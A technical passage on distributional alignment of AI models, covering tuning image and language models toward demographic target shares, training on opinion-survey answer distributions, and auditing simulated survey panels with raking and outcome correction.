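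Cheetahs had no explicit target because nearly every original picture showed one of the six animals, so fixing five shares seemed to fix the sixth. A sixth target would also have made the equations for α nearly redundant. But after tuning, 8.3% of the pictures showed none of the six animals, and some showed cats or dogs. These pictures took up part of the share left for cheetahs. A pollster can safely omit the last category of a margin because weighting never creates respondents outside the existing categories.

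The pictures also got worse. More of them blended several animals, and the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. Smith and colleagues adjusted the real images to equal shares before this comparison, so the new mix of animals doesn't explain the increase. The reward method left the shares almost unchanged.

Another method changes individual images instead of making some kinds of image more frequent. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to balance the people it generates from occupation prompts. Suppose a classifier labels 20 faces in a batch of 24 as male and four as female, and the target is half of each. The method finds the assignment of target labels that requires the least total change. It typically keeps the four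 female faces as female and assigns about eight of the male faces to the female label, starting with those closest to it. Training then pushes the faces with sufficiently certain assignments towards their assigned labels. Another part of the objective keeps each image similar to the one the original model generates from the same noise.

In survey terms, this is like changing some respondents' answers without changing their weights. It isn't an exponential tilt, and it can create a kind of image that was missing from the batch.

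The table shows the average difference between the groups' shares, where zero means perfect balance. For gender, a difference of 0.67 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.16 means a split of 58% to 42%.

| Tuned to balance | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
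| Every combination | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Balancing one characteristic did not improve the balance of the other, just as weighting a poll by age may not correct its mix of education levels. Balancing combinations of the two characteristics improved both, but it also reduced the share of old people from 20.2% to 14.7%, although age had no target.

Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% old people within each combination of gender and race, because a model could meet an overall target while still showing mostly young white women and old Black men. The overall share of old people came to 24.8%. The shares for individual occupations still varied, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, so some missed the target.

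Prompts without a target are a harder test. When Smith and colleagues tried their tuned Gemma model on six professions left out of training, the imbalance fell for four and rose for two. We might expect this mixed result if the targets don't determine α for a new prompt. But Shen and colleagues also left out of training all the occupations in the table above, and the improvement there was large. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations, while Smith and colleagues trained on eight, which may explain much of the difference.

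Even so, their improvement depended on the wording of the prompt. They trained on a single sentence template. Training reduced the racial difference from 0.42 to 0.09 for 50 new occupations in that template, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for more varied prompts, such as a request for an oil painting of a philosopher reading.

### The classifier defines the target

A developer can tune a model's outputs to fixed shares only for features that a program can measure. Survey respondents usually report their own age or education, but a classifier or a set of rules labels the features of generated text and images. The developer therefore tunes the model to match those labels, including the wrong ones.

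Suppose the target is 25% old people. The classifier recognizes 80% of old faces and wrongly labels 10% of young ones as old. If s is the true share of old people, the measured share is

0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

The measured share is 25% when the true share, s, is 21.4%. A model can therefore hit the measured target exactly while its true share is 3.6 percentage points too low, and more outputs or better training would not close this gap.

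Smith and colleagues used a simple rule to identify the character's gender in the Gemma stories. If the second sentence begins with "he" or "she", the program takes the gender from that pronoun. Otherwise, it looks in the first sentence for a title such as "Mrs." or a first name that it can classify. If it finds neither, it records the gender as unknown, even if a later pronoun makes it clear. The researchers acknowledge the rule's limitations and consider it sufficient for a proof of concept.

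The target built from these labels leaves another gap. A female character counts as 1, a male character as −1 and an unknown one as 0, and the target is an average of zero. Equal numbers of men and women meet this target, but so would a set of stories in which the rule never finds a gender. The KL term discourages such a large change but doesn't rule it out. The paper's measure of imbalance wouldn't reveal a partial shift toward unknown cases, because it leaves them out.

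Training an image model to match a classifier's labels can also make the classifier less accurate on that model's images. When Shen and colleagues tuned the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise from the image, the model got better at producing faces that the classifier labeled as one gender although they looked like the other. They recommend tuning the part that interprets the prompt instead. Survey weighting doesn't have this problem, because a respondent's recorded age doesn't change when an analyst adjusts the weights. Shen and colleagues evaluated their results with separately trained classifiers, which can catch images that only the first classifier mislabels, but not mistakes that all the classifiers make.

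Researchers also have to choose the categories. Shen and colleagues treated gender as binary and identified groups from faces alone, which they warn may marginalize people with atypical facial features. They also merged the seven racial categories in their face dataset into four because their classifiers couldn't reliably tell some of them apart. One merged category contains white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, and a model could meet its target of a quarter of the images without generating any Middle Eastern or Latino faces.

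## Experiments that train models on survey answer distributions

Tuning a model to a few fixed shares requires one target per feature, but distributional pluralism requires one per question. Opinion surveys supply thousands of these question-level targets, so researchers have trained models on the answer shares for some questions and tested the models on others.

### Survey answers as targets

Most of these experiments use one of two datasets. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, with answer shares for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's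 Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with answer shares by country.

These shares are estimates. Santurkar and colleagues applied Pew's survey weights, so any bias the weights don't correct becomes part of the target. Durmus and colleagues give an unweighted formula, which divides the number of respondents who chose an answer by the number who answered the question. If a national sample is skewed, the resulting shares describe the sample rather than the country.

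To compare a model with a survey, researchers need a measure of the distance between their answer distributions. Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon distance ignore the order of the answers, while Wasserstein distance takes it into account. To compute Wasserstein distance, researchers number the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then find the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where movement is the share moved times the number of steps.

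The table applies both to an OpinionQA question about how much priority the federal government should give to increasing education spending. The public's shares are real, but the three models are invented.

| Answer | Public | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 100% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 54.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0% |
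| Should not be done | 3.9% | 3.9% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Models A and B both misplace 20% of the answers, so their total variation distances are equal. But Model A moves those answers one step, while Model B moves them three, from strong support to outright opposition. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far answers move. They divide it by its largest possible value, which is 3 for four answer options, and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score. Model C scores 0.79 even though it always gives the most popular answer, so a model can score high without any variety in its answers.

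Sampling error limits how small these distances can meaningfully get. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, repeatedly resampled OpinionQA's respondents and compared each new sample's answers with the original. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.031. It was larger for groups with few respondents, reaching 0.043 for people who had not finished high school, compared with 0.013 for people aged 65 and over. Resampling cannot detect bias from people who never answered, so a model could match the survey this closely and still be wrong about the population.

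### Why tuned assistants start far from the public

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback moved models' answers further from those of the US public. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put Joe Biden's approval above 99%. Durmus and colleagues found similar confidence when they asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose.

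Those models are old, but newer ones still concentrate their probability on one answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the exact probabilities that base and tuned models assign when choosing among 30 numbers. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gives 17 a probability of about 3%, close to an even choice, while the tuned version gives it 99.96%. Tuning doesn't lead every model to the same number. In another pair, the base model's most likely number is 17, at 18%, while the tuned model gives 15 a probability of 99%.

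A milder version of this occurs with survey questions. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and 2.32 bits when five answers are equally common. On a questionnaire about decision-making, real people's answers had an average entropy of 2.20 bits. Simulated answers had 1.24 bits when the prompt gave no information about the person, and 60% of them fell on the midpoint.

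One cause is the reward tilt, which can turn a modest preference into near-certainty. But Jang and colleagues found the same concentration in Mistral-7B, which its developers say was tuned by supervised training on example answers, without reinforcement learning. Supervised training can also have this effect, because if every prompt in the training data has a single answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with certainty.

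Jang and colleagues also took a base model and gradually added the parameter changes produced by instruction tuning. For Qwen2.5, the total variation distance from stated targets was 0.20 with none of the changes, 0.46 with all of them, and 0.52 with 1.25 times the full changes.

Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, does not fix the most extreme cases. If the log probabilities of two answers differ by 14 nats, producing a 70/30 split takes a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

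The concentration reduces accuracy most on divisive questions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behavior, found that base models were generally more accurate than tuned models where people disagreed, and less accurate where they agreed. Yet tuned models can often estimate the disagreement when asked about it directly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the public's answer shares on 100 OpinionQA questions, the average distance from the actual shares was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of simulated people.

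### Training on answer shares

The usual repair is to train on all the answer shares instead of a single answer. If P holds the survey's shares and Q the model's probabilities, the cross-entropy loss for one question is

loss = −sum over answers of P(answer) × log Q(answer)

Adding and subtracting the sum of P × log P splits this into two parts:

loss = −sum of P × log P + KL(P || Q)

The first part depends only on the survey, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which means the model's probabilities match the survey exactly. On the education question, a perfect match has a loss of 1.03 and an even split has a loss of 1.39. A model that gives "a top priority" 97% and each other answer 1% has a loss of 2.14, which is worse than the even split, although the model favors the majority answer.

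The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is Q − P, the model's probability for that answer minus its share in the survey. Each training step therefore raises the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often, until Q matches P. This loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, unlike the loss in reward tuning with a KL penalty. A flexible enough model could memorize the survey shares, so the real test is how well it predicts them for new questions.

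Suh and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys that OpinionQA doesn't include, with answer shares for 22 groups. They trained four base models to predict a group's answer shares from the question and a description of the group. They then tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances.

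| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split between answers | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
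| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Before training on survey data, Llama-2-7B did barely better than predicting an even split across the answers. Training cut the OpinionQA distances by about a third or more, but the smallest was still three times the sampling error. Adding more data would reduce the distance slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave about three quarters of the improvement from the full dataset, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

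The models also learned differences between groups. Suh and colleagues trained on answers from people at only two levels of education, then checked predictions for the other levels. The trained Llama-2-7B came closer to a group's real answers when the prompt named that group or one with similar education, but the untrained model showed no such pattern. Predictions also improved for age groups absent from the training data.

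Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on the national shares in OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. Afterward it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones.

A large part of this gain may come from making the model less certain. Jo also tried changing only the temperature, without training the model, and used one setting for all questions. This lowered the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. But temperature can't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong answer first. Even when Jo used the correct shares to choose the best temperature for each question, the distance was 0.11, barely better than the trained model's distance on questions it hadn't seen.

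Jo then trained on one topic at a time and tested on seven others. Results improved for nearly every combination, but much more for some than for others. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on questions about technology companies helped with questions about online dating and social media. Survey weighting likewise helps only with answers related to the characteristics it matches.

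Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on national answer shares from the World Values Survey, then tested them on new questions, new countries and a second survey not used in training. Their models outperformed the alternatives but were still inaccurate, especially on new questions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) found that estimates from earlier training methods usually stayed close to the answer shares in the training set and added little to them. Developers should therefore check whether a trained model beats both the untrained model and the training-set shares.

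### Correcting the predictions afterward

The language model doesn't need training if its stated shares are wrong in a consistent way. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that predicts the human share for an answer from the model's share. For example, if the model gives four answers shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, each answer is one training case, with 60% paired with 25% in the first. The researchers then used the regression to correct the model's shares on new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

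The researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, scoring alignment out of 100. Naming a demographic group in the prompt didn't consistently help, but the regression raised the score in 95% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points. Human answers to one to ten questions were usually enough to fit it. For the five main models, the regression raised the average score from 64 to 85 when the answer shares came from the model's repeated answers, but only from 80 to 85 when the model stated the shares directly.

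A regression can't learn much about public opinion from so few examples, and some of the scores suggest that it learned very little. On the World Values Survey, with no group in the prompt, nine of the 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, across four models. This would happen if the regression predicted the same number for every answer, whatever the model's shares were. Rescaling would then turn those predictions into an even split. An even split can score far better than an overconfident model, even though it contains no information about the question.

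The correction also helped some groups and hurt others. The table shows scores for stated shares on a global survey about science and health, averaged across the five main models.

| Region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

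Kambhatla and colleagues fitted one regression to all groups, so a correction that suits the average group can worsen predictions for a group that was already predicted well. One weak model, OLMo-2-7B, accounts for about 70% of the South American gain. With only four to six test cases per group, few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

### Building a distribution out of groups

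Two other methods use no survey answers for training. They produce a separate answer distribution for each of several groups, then combine them.

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model writes a comment on a survey question. Given one comment at a time, a larger model assigns a probability to each answer. The method then averages these probabilities, using weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

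On GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance by 15%. The reduction was 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria, unsurprisingly, since the news and posts were mostly American and Western. No set of weights could have supplied the missing Nigerian views, just as survey weighting can't supply the answers of a group with no respondents. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of African culture, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by another 7%.

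The average can also give the largest share to a group's most popular answer and still get the shares wrong. Suh and colleagues found that Modular Pluralism reduced the error rate in predicting that answer from 73% to 56% on OpinionQA, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than the even split's 0.178.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use finer groups. For each question and country, the method always includes age and sex, and a language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are relevant. Since most countries publish only the margins in a comparable form, the method multiplies them:

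group's weight = share of its age and sex × share of its education × share of its religion × ...

This assumes that the characteristics are unrelated. In the earlier example, where 40% of the population is young and 35% has a degree, it would estimate that 14% is young and has a degree. Raking gave 11.8%, and the true share could have been 20%.

A language model then removes groups it rates as implausible, and the method rescales the remaining weights. Only 33% of the original combinations remain. This filter can undo the match to the margins, which a pollster would restore by raking again after deleting cells. In the paper's example, a question asking Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, the filter removed all Muslims with a university-level education and all Muslims aged 65 or over. Based on the weights the paper lists, the Muslim share falls from 5.9% to 2.5%.

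For each remaining group, the model invents a typical person and writes one to three opinions that person might hold. It then gives answer probabilities for each opinion, which the method averages within the group and across groups. Each opinion may still put nearly all the probability on one answer, but averaging over different opinions spreads it across more answers.

The number of opinions on each side therefore matters a great deal, and no survey determines it. For nonreligious Belgian men with a university-level education, the model wrote one opinion that Germany had too much influence, one that it had about the right amount, and one that it had too little. If each opinion always led to its matching answer, the group's predicted answers would split into equal thirds regardless of what such men think.

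The method nevertheless did better overall than Modular Pluralism across all 28,763 country-question pairs, which cover 131 countries. The table gives average Jensen–Shannon distances. The last two columns cover only questions held out from training, to allow a fair comparison with Cao and colleagues' method.

| Model | Direct prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism | Cao and colleagues, held-out questions | Demographic Pluralism, held-out questions |
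|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Training on survey answers gave both the best result on the held-out questions, with Mistral-7B, and the worst, with Qwen2.5-7B. Demographic Pluralism was much steadier across models, but it had other weak cases. On a subset of health and environment questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.275 with one opinion per group and 0.328 with several, where lower is better. Using a larger model to write the opinions made the results worse.

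Including several opinions seems to matter more than including demographic groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the groups but keeping several opinions raised the distance from 0.268 to 0.306, while keeping the groups but allowing only one opinion in each raised it to 0.385. Flattening the answer distribution can't fully explain the results, because the method also had the lowest distance on questions where more than 60% of people gave the same answer.

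The table uses equal weights for all groups, which slightly outperformed population weights with every model. In the Belgian example, equal weights would raise the Muslim share to 14%. Population weights would give exactly the right national shares if both the weights and the group predictions were accurate, so at least one must be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. Equal weights also spread the average more evenly across groups, which lets more of their individual errors cancel, as Kish's formula would suggest.

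### From multiple choice to conversation

A good match on survey questions says little about what a model tells its users. The regression and Demographic Pluralism only produce estimates of public opinion. They leave the model itself unchanged, so someone who asks it about the death penalty gets the same reply as before. (Reweighting simulated respondents has the same limitation.)

Jo tested whether training a model on answer shares also changes how it responds in ordinary conversation, comparing 100 responses to each of eight prompts before and after training on OpinionQA. Two of the prompts asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo saw no difference, which makes sense because the training only adjusted the probabilities of answer letters such as A and B.

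The training did make the model less certain and less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all the subjects that Jo shows. The uncertainty therefore spread to questions in the same format, even though they have only one right answer, but not visibly to conversations about the same political subjects. This evidence comes from one small model and an informal reading of its responses, but it is the most direct available here, and it counts against assuming that survey training carries over to conversation.

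Training on free-form answers had more visible effects, though not useful ones. Jo trained the same model on the game show Family Feud, in which 100 people give short answers to questions such as what people read besides books. On unseen questions, the total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The model also learned to stop early, cutting off about one in three short stories and consistently ending its jokes before the punchline.

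In conversation, a model can also give replies that fit no survey category. Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It chose "depends on the situation", then added that as an AI it doesn't make moral judgments. A developer would have to decide how to count such a reply before comparing it with a population's answers.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares whole texts from models with matched samples of human writing, which avoids the need for fixed categories. Across three tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction, the models covered less of the human range and tended to cluster near its center. Making this comparison before and after survey training would test carry-over much better than another set of multiple-choice questions would.

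## Audits of simulated respondents matched to census margins

Researchers can simulate a survey without retraining a model by having it answer as several hundred personas. One persona might be a woman aged 35 to 44 in the Midwest with a college degree. The mix of personas matches the census, sometimes after raking.

In 2026, Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the simulated answers tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. The average error was roughly 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, according to *Statistical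 Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of such methods. Pew's opt-in samples of real people had an average error of 8.4 points before weighting, though on different questions.

### How the answer format changes the result

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* audits panels of up to 500 simulated profiles, each with four attributes such as gender, age, region and education. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash simulated the panels' answers to six check-all-that-apply questions from surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra also answered one of these questions, about life events. The author has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but the results count against the usual way of validating them.

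The model answered for each profile in two formats, one listing the options that applied and the other giving every option a probability. The audit averaged these probabilities across the panel. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between an option's share in the panel and its real share. It covers the three questions for which the panel and the survey represented the same population.

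| Question | Options | Models | Error with lists | Error with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media use, US | 5 | 3 | 8.7–16.8 | 4.0–9.6 |
| Life events, US | 13 | 5 | 8.8–11.8 | 2.2–5.3 |
| Most important issues, Germany | 16 | 3 | 11.4–16.3 | 6.7–35.5 |

Lists did badly partly because many options were chosen by nobody on the panel. This happened in 66 of 128 cases, counting each option once per model. For example, 22.1% of real Americans had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models no simulated American had. If most people in every group have not visited one, a model that gives each profile its group's most likely answer will produce no visits. Probabilities avoid this because the model can give every profile a 20% chance of a visit.

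The German question let respondents choose at most two issues, so the probabilities for each profile should add up to no more than 200%. Two models' totals averaged 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for real people. Scaling each profile's probabilities down to a total of at most 200% cut those models' errors from 26.8 and 35.5 points to 3.5 and 5.2.

### Why correct margins did not repair the answers

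The panels' margins were off by as much as 5.4 percentage points, because the audit took the first 500 profiles from larger files. Raking corrected the margins but hardly changed the results. The average error over all six questions rose from 17.56 to 17.71 points with lists and fell from 10.64 to 10.60 with probabilities.

As with reweighted raters, if raking moves a group's share by 5.4 points and its answers differ from everyone else's by 20 points, the total moves by 1.1 points. With lists, the groups often didn't differ at all. When the audit compared 30 demographic groups using two models, only four or five of the 13 life events varied between groups. If no group reports an emergency room visit, the estimate is zero whatever the weights.

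Correct margins can even make an estimate worse, as Hou and Wang show with two groups:

| | Share of group A | Yes in group A | Share of group B | Yes in group B | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulated panel | 70% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 52% |
| Panel after weighting | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 60% |

The simulated people in both groups say yes 10 points too often. Before weighting, the panel also has too many people from group A, who say yes less often. This lowers the total by 8 points, so it is only 2 points too high. Weighting corrects the mix of groups, and the total is then 10 points too high. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) call an error in the mix of people the wrong "who" and an error in their answers the wrong "what", and reweighting can address only the wrong "who".

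A panel may therefore match a published total because its errors cancel. The simulated people may also contribute little to its accuracy. In the audit, the same models also estimated each option's share of the population directly, without any profiles. Over nine pairs of model and question, these direct estimates had an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for panels that gave lists, and they were more accurate in all nine. Panels that gave probabilities had a slightly lower average error than the direct estimates, at 5.3 points, after the German probabilities were scaled.

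Neither the direct estimates nor the panels did well for three narrow demographic groups whose answers had never been published. The direct estimates were off by an average of 7.5 points and the panels by 7.7, even when the audit counted only the better format for each model and group. Using the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points, so adding demographic details to the prompt gave no advantage over ignoring them. Tigre and Souto cite a similar contrast from Morris and colleagues, whose simulated totals were within about 4 points on a frequently polled question but 10 to 18 points off on new questions about immigration. Models may do better on familiar questions because they have learned the published results, though the audit could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

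### Which population the personas match

Even a simple check of who is in a panel depends on the official figures chosen for comparison. Song and Hong compared Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's set of one million Korean personas, with several official counts by sex, age group and province. They measured the differences by total variation distance, which equals the largest error in the share of any group defined by those three characteristics.

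| Official count | Distance before raking | Distance after raking | Range of weights | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 points | 0.73 points | 0.913–1.093 | 1.0017 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.68 points | 0.971–1.031 | 1.0001 |
| Census of Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.56 points | 0.54 points | 0.986–1.013 | 1.0000 |

The personas are the same in every row. Part of the difference between rows comes from the date of the population figures. Between January 2025 and April 2026, people aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3% of adults on the register, while their share of the personas stayed at 15.2%. The definition of the population matters too. The register includes Koreans living abroad, but the census counts people who usually live in the country. Including foreign residents in the 2024 census figures raises the distance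 from 0.56 to 1.42 points.

Weighting barely reduced the effective sample size. By Kish's formula, raking the million personas to the April 2026 register left an effective size of about 998,300. Post-stratifying on all 204 combinations of age, sex and province matched the register exactly and still left about 997,900. The reduction was small because the personas were already close to the register, so the weights also had little error to remove. If the simulated people in each combination answered exactly like real ones, any percentage estimated from the unweighted personas would be off by at most 1.81 points. The wrong mix of ages, sexes and provinces could then explain only a small part of an error as large as Pew's 12 points.

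Other characteristics in the same dataset fit much less well. NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation without interacting. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, checked the results against official tables using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The association between field of study and occupation was 0.08 among the personas and 0.24 among real graduates. The association between sex and occupation was 0.21 among the personas and 0.36 in official statistics, and the personas' share of women in male-dominated occupations was two to three times too high. The size of this second mismatch depends on how Bae sorts job titles into official categories, and with some ways of sorting them it falls below Bae's threshold for a failure.

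Song and Hong's weights could not fix these occupations, because post-stratification to the April 2026 register gave weights only between 0.874 and 1.235. Suppose women hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation but make up 30% of its personas. Even if every woman had the lowest weight and every man the highest, women would still make up 23% of the weighted personas. A user could add sex by occupation as a target, but would have to know that this combination was wrong.

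### Calibrating generated populations

Adding targets usually makes weights less equal. In *SemaPop*, Qin, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a generated population. SemaPop produces records of people for transport planning, with attributes such as age, income, cars and daily trips. A language model first writes a persona for each person in the training data, and a second model learns to generate records from a persona and random noise. They trained and tested SemaPop on a synthetic copy of the Swedish population, so their results don't show how well its records match real Swedes.

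The generated records were raked to target margins for age, income, household type, household cars and public transport trips, using 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 iterations. The effective sample size fell as the number of iterations grew. More iterations left the records themselves unchanged but concentrated most of the weight in fewer of them, making the population less diverse in that sense.

Qin and colleagues compared two versions of the generator. One had an extra term in its training loss:

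penalty = 0.4 × average error in the margins

The version with the penalty kept a larger effective sample size at every level of raking. After the first five iterations, its errors in single attributes and in pairs of attributes also stayed stable, while both grew in the version without the penalty. Raking should bring the margins it adjusts closer to their targets, so the growing error may come from attributes other than the five raked attributes.

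The penalty helps because weighting has a smaller design effect when the generator's output is already close to the target. Suppose the target is for 20% of people to live without a car. By the formula for raising a single feature, the design effect is 1.47 if the generator produces 5%, but only 1.02 if training has already brought the share to 15%. The penalty used margins from the training data, so it should help less when a planner later wants a very different population.

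SemaPop's comparison with other generators is further evidence that matching the margins is a poor guide to how well a model reproduces combinations of attributes. Across nine models, the error in single attributes ranged only from 0.0104 to 0.0119, but the share of generated records whose combination of attributes occurred anywhere in the reference population ranged from 4% to 74%.

### Correcting the answers with real ones

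Outcome correction uses a small number of real answers to correct for errors in a model's predicted answers. The model predicts an answer for each real respondent and for each profile in a larger set from the same population. The average difference between the respondents' predicted and real answers estimates the model's error. For example, suppose the model predicts that 60% of the profiles would say yes. For 100 real respondents, it predicts 61%, but only 51% say yes. The model's estimated error is therefore 10 percentage points, and subtracting it from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

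The general formula has a setting, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the profiles) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) over the real respondents

If λ is zero, the formula gives an ordinary survey average. For any fixed λ, the model's bias cancels because the formula adds the average prediction once and subtracts it once. This requires the real respondents and the profiles to be random samples of the same population. Margin weighting needs only known characteristics and works for every question in a survey, whereas outcome correction needs real answers to each question it corrects.

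A biased model can still be useful here, provided that its predictions vary with people's real answers. With n real respondents and M other profiles, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of answers − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of predictions) ÷ n + λ² × variance of predictions ÷ M

In Hou and Wang's example, n is 100, M is 900, the variances of the answers and predictions are 0.25 and 0.09, and their covariance is 0.09, which gives a correlation of 0.6. With the best λ, 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 148 real answers alone. The last two rows below use the same formula with a correlation of 0.2, which Tigre and Souto cite from a study of digital twins built from at least 500 earlier answers per person.

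| Correlation between predictions and answers | λ | What 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 147 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 (best) | 148 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 (best) | 104 |

When a model's predictions are weak, relying fully on it is worse than ignoring it. In experiments by Krsteski and colleagues, which Hou and Wang review, correction with a tuned λ raised the effective sample size by about 14% for one question about diet, while setting λ to 1 (full reliance on the model) lowered it.

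Even an unlimited number of profiles would raise the 148 only to 156, and asking the model about the same profile repeatedly doesn't count as adding profiles. Without correction, a larger simulated panel can be misleading. Hou and Wang calculate that if the true share is 45% and the model answers yes 50% of the time, a standard 95% confidence interval contains the truth 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

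Nonresponse is a problem for correction, as it is for polling. Tigre and Souto require a complete list of the people invited, a record of who answered, and a realistic chance that every kind of person will respond. They allow response to depend on recorded characteristics, but not on the missing answers themselves. When they broke this last condition in simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

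A single correction for the whole population can make estimates for some groups worse, as Kambhatla and colleagues' regression can. Tigre and Souto cite a case from Krsteski and colleagues in which such a correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%.

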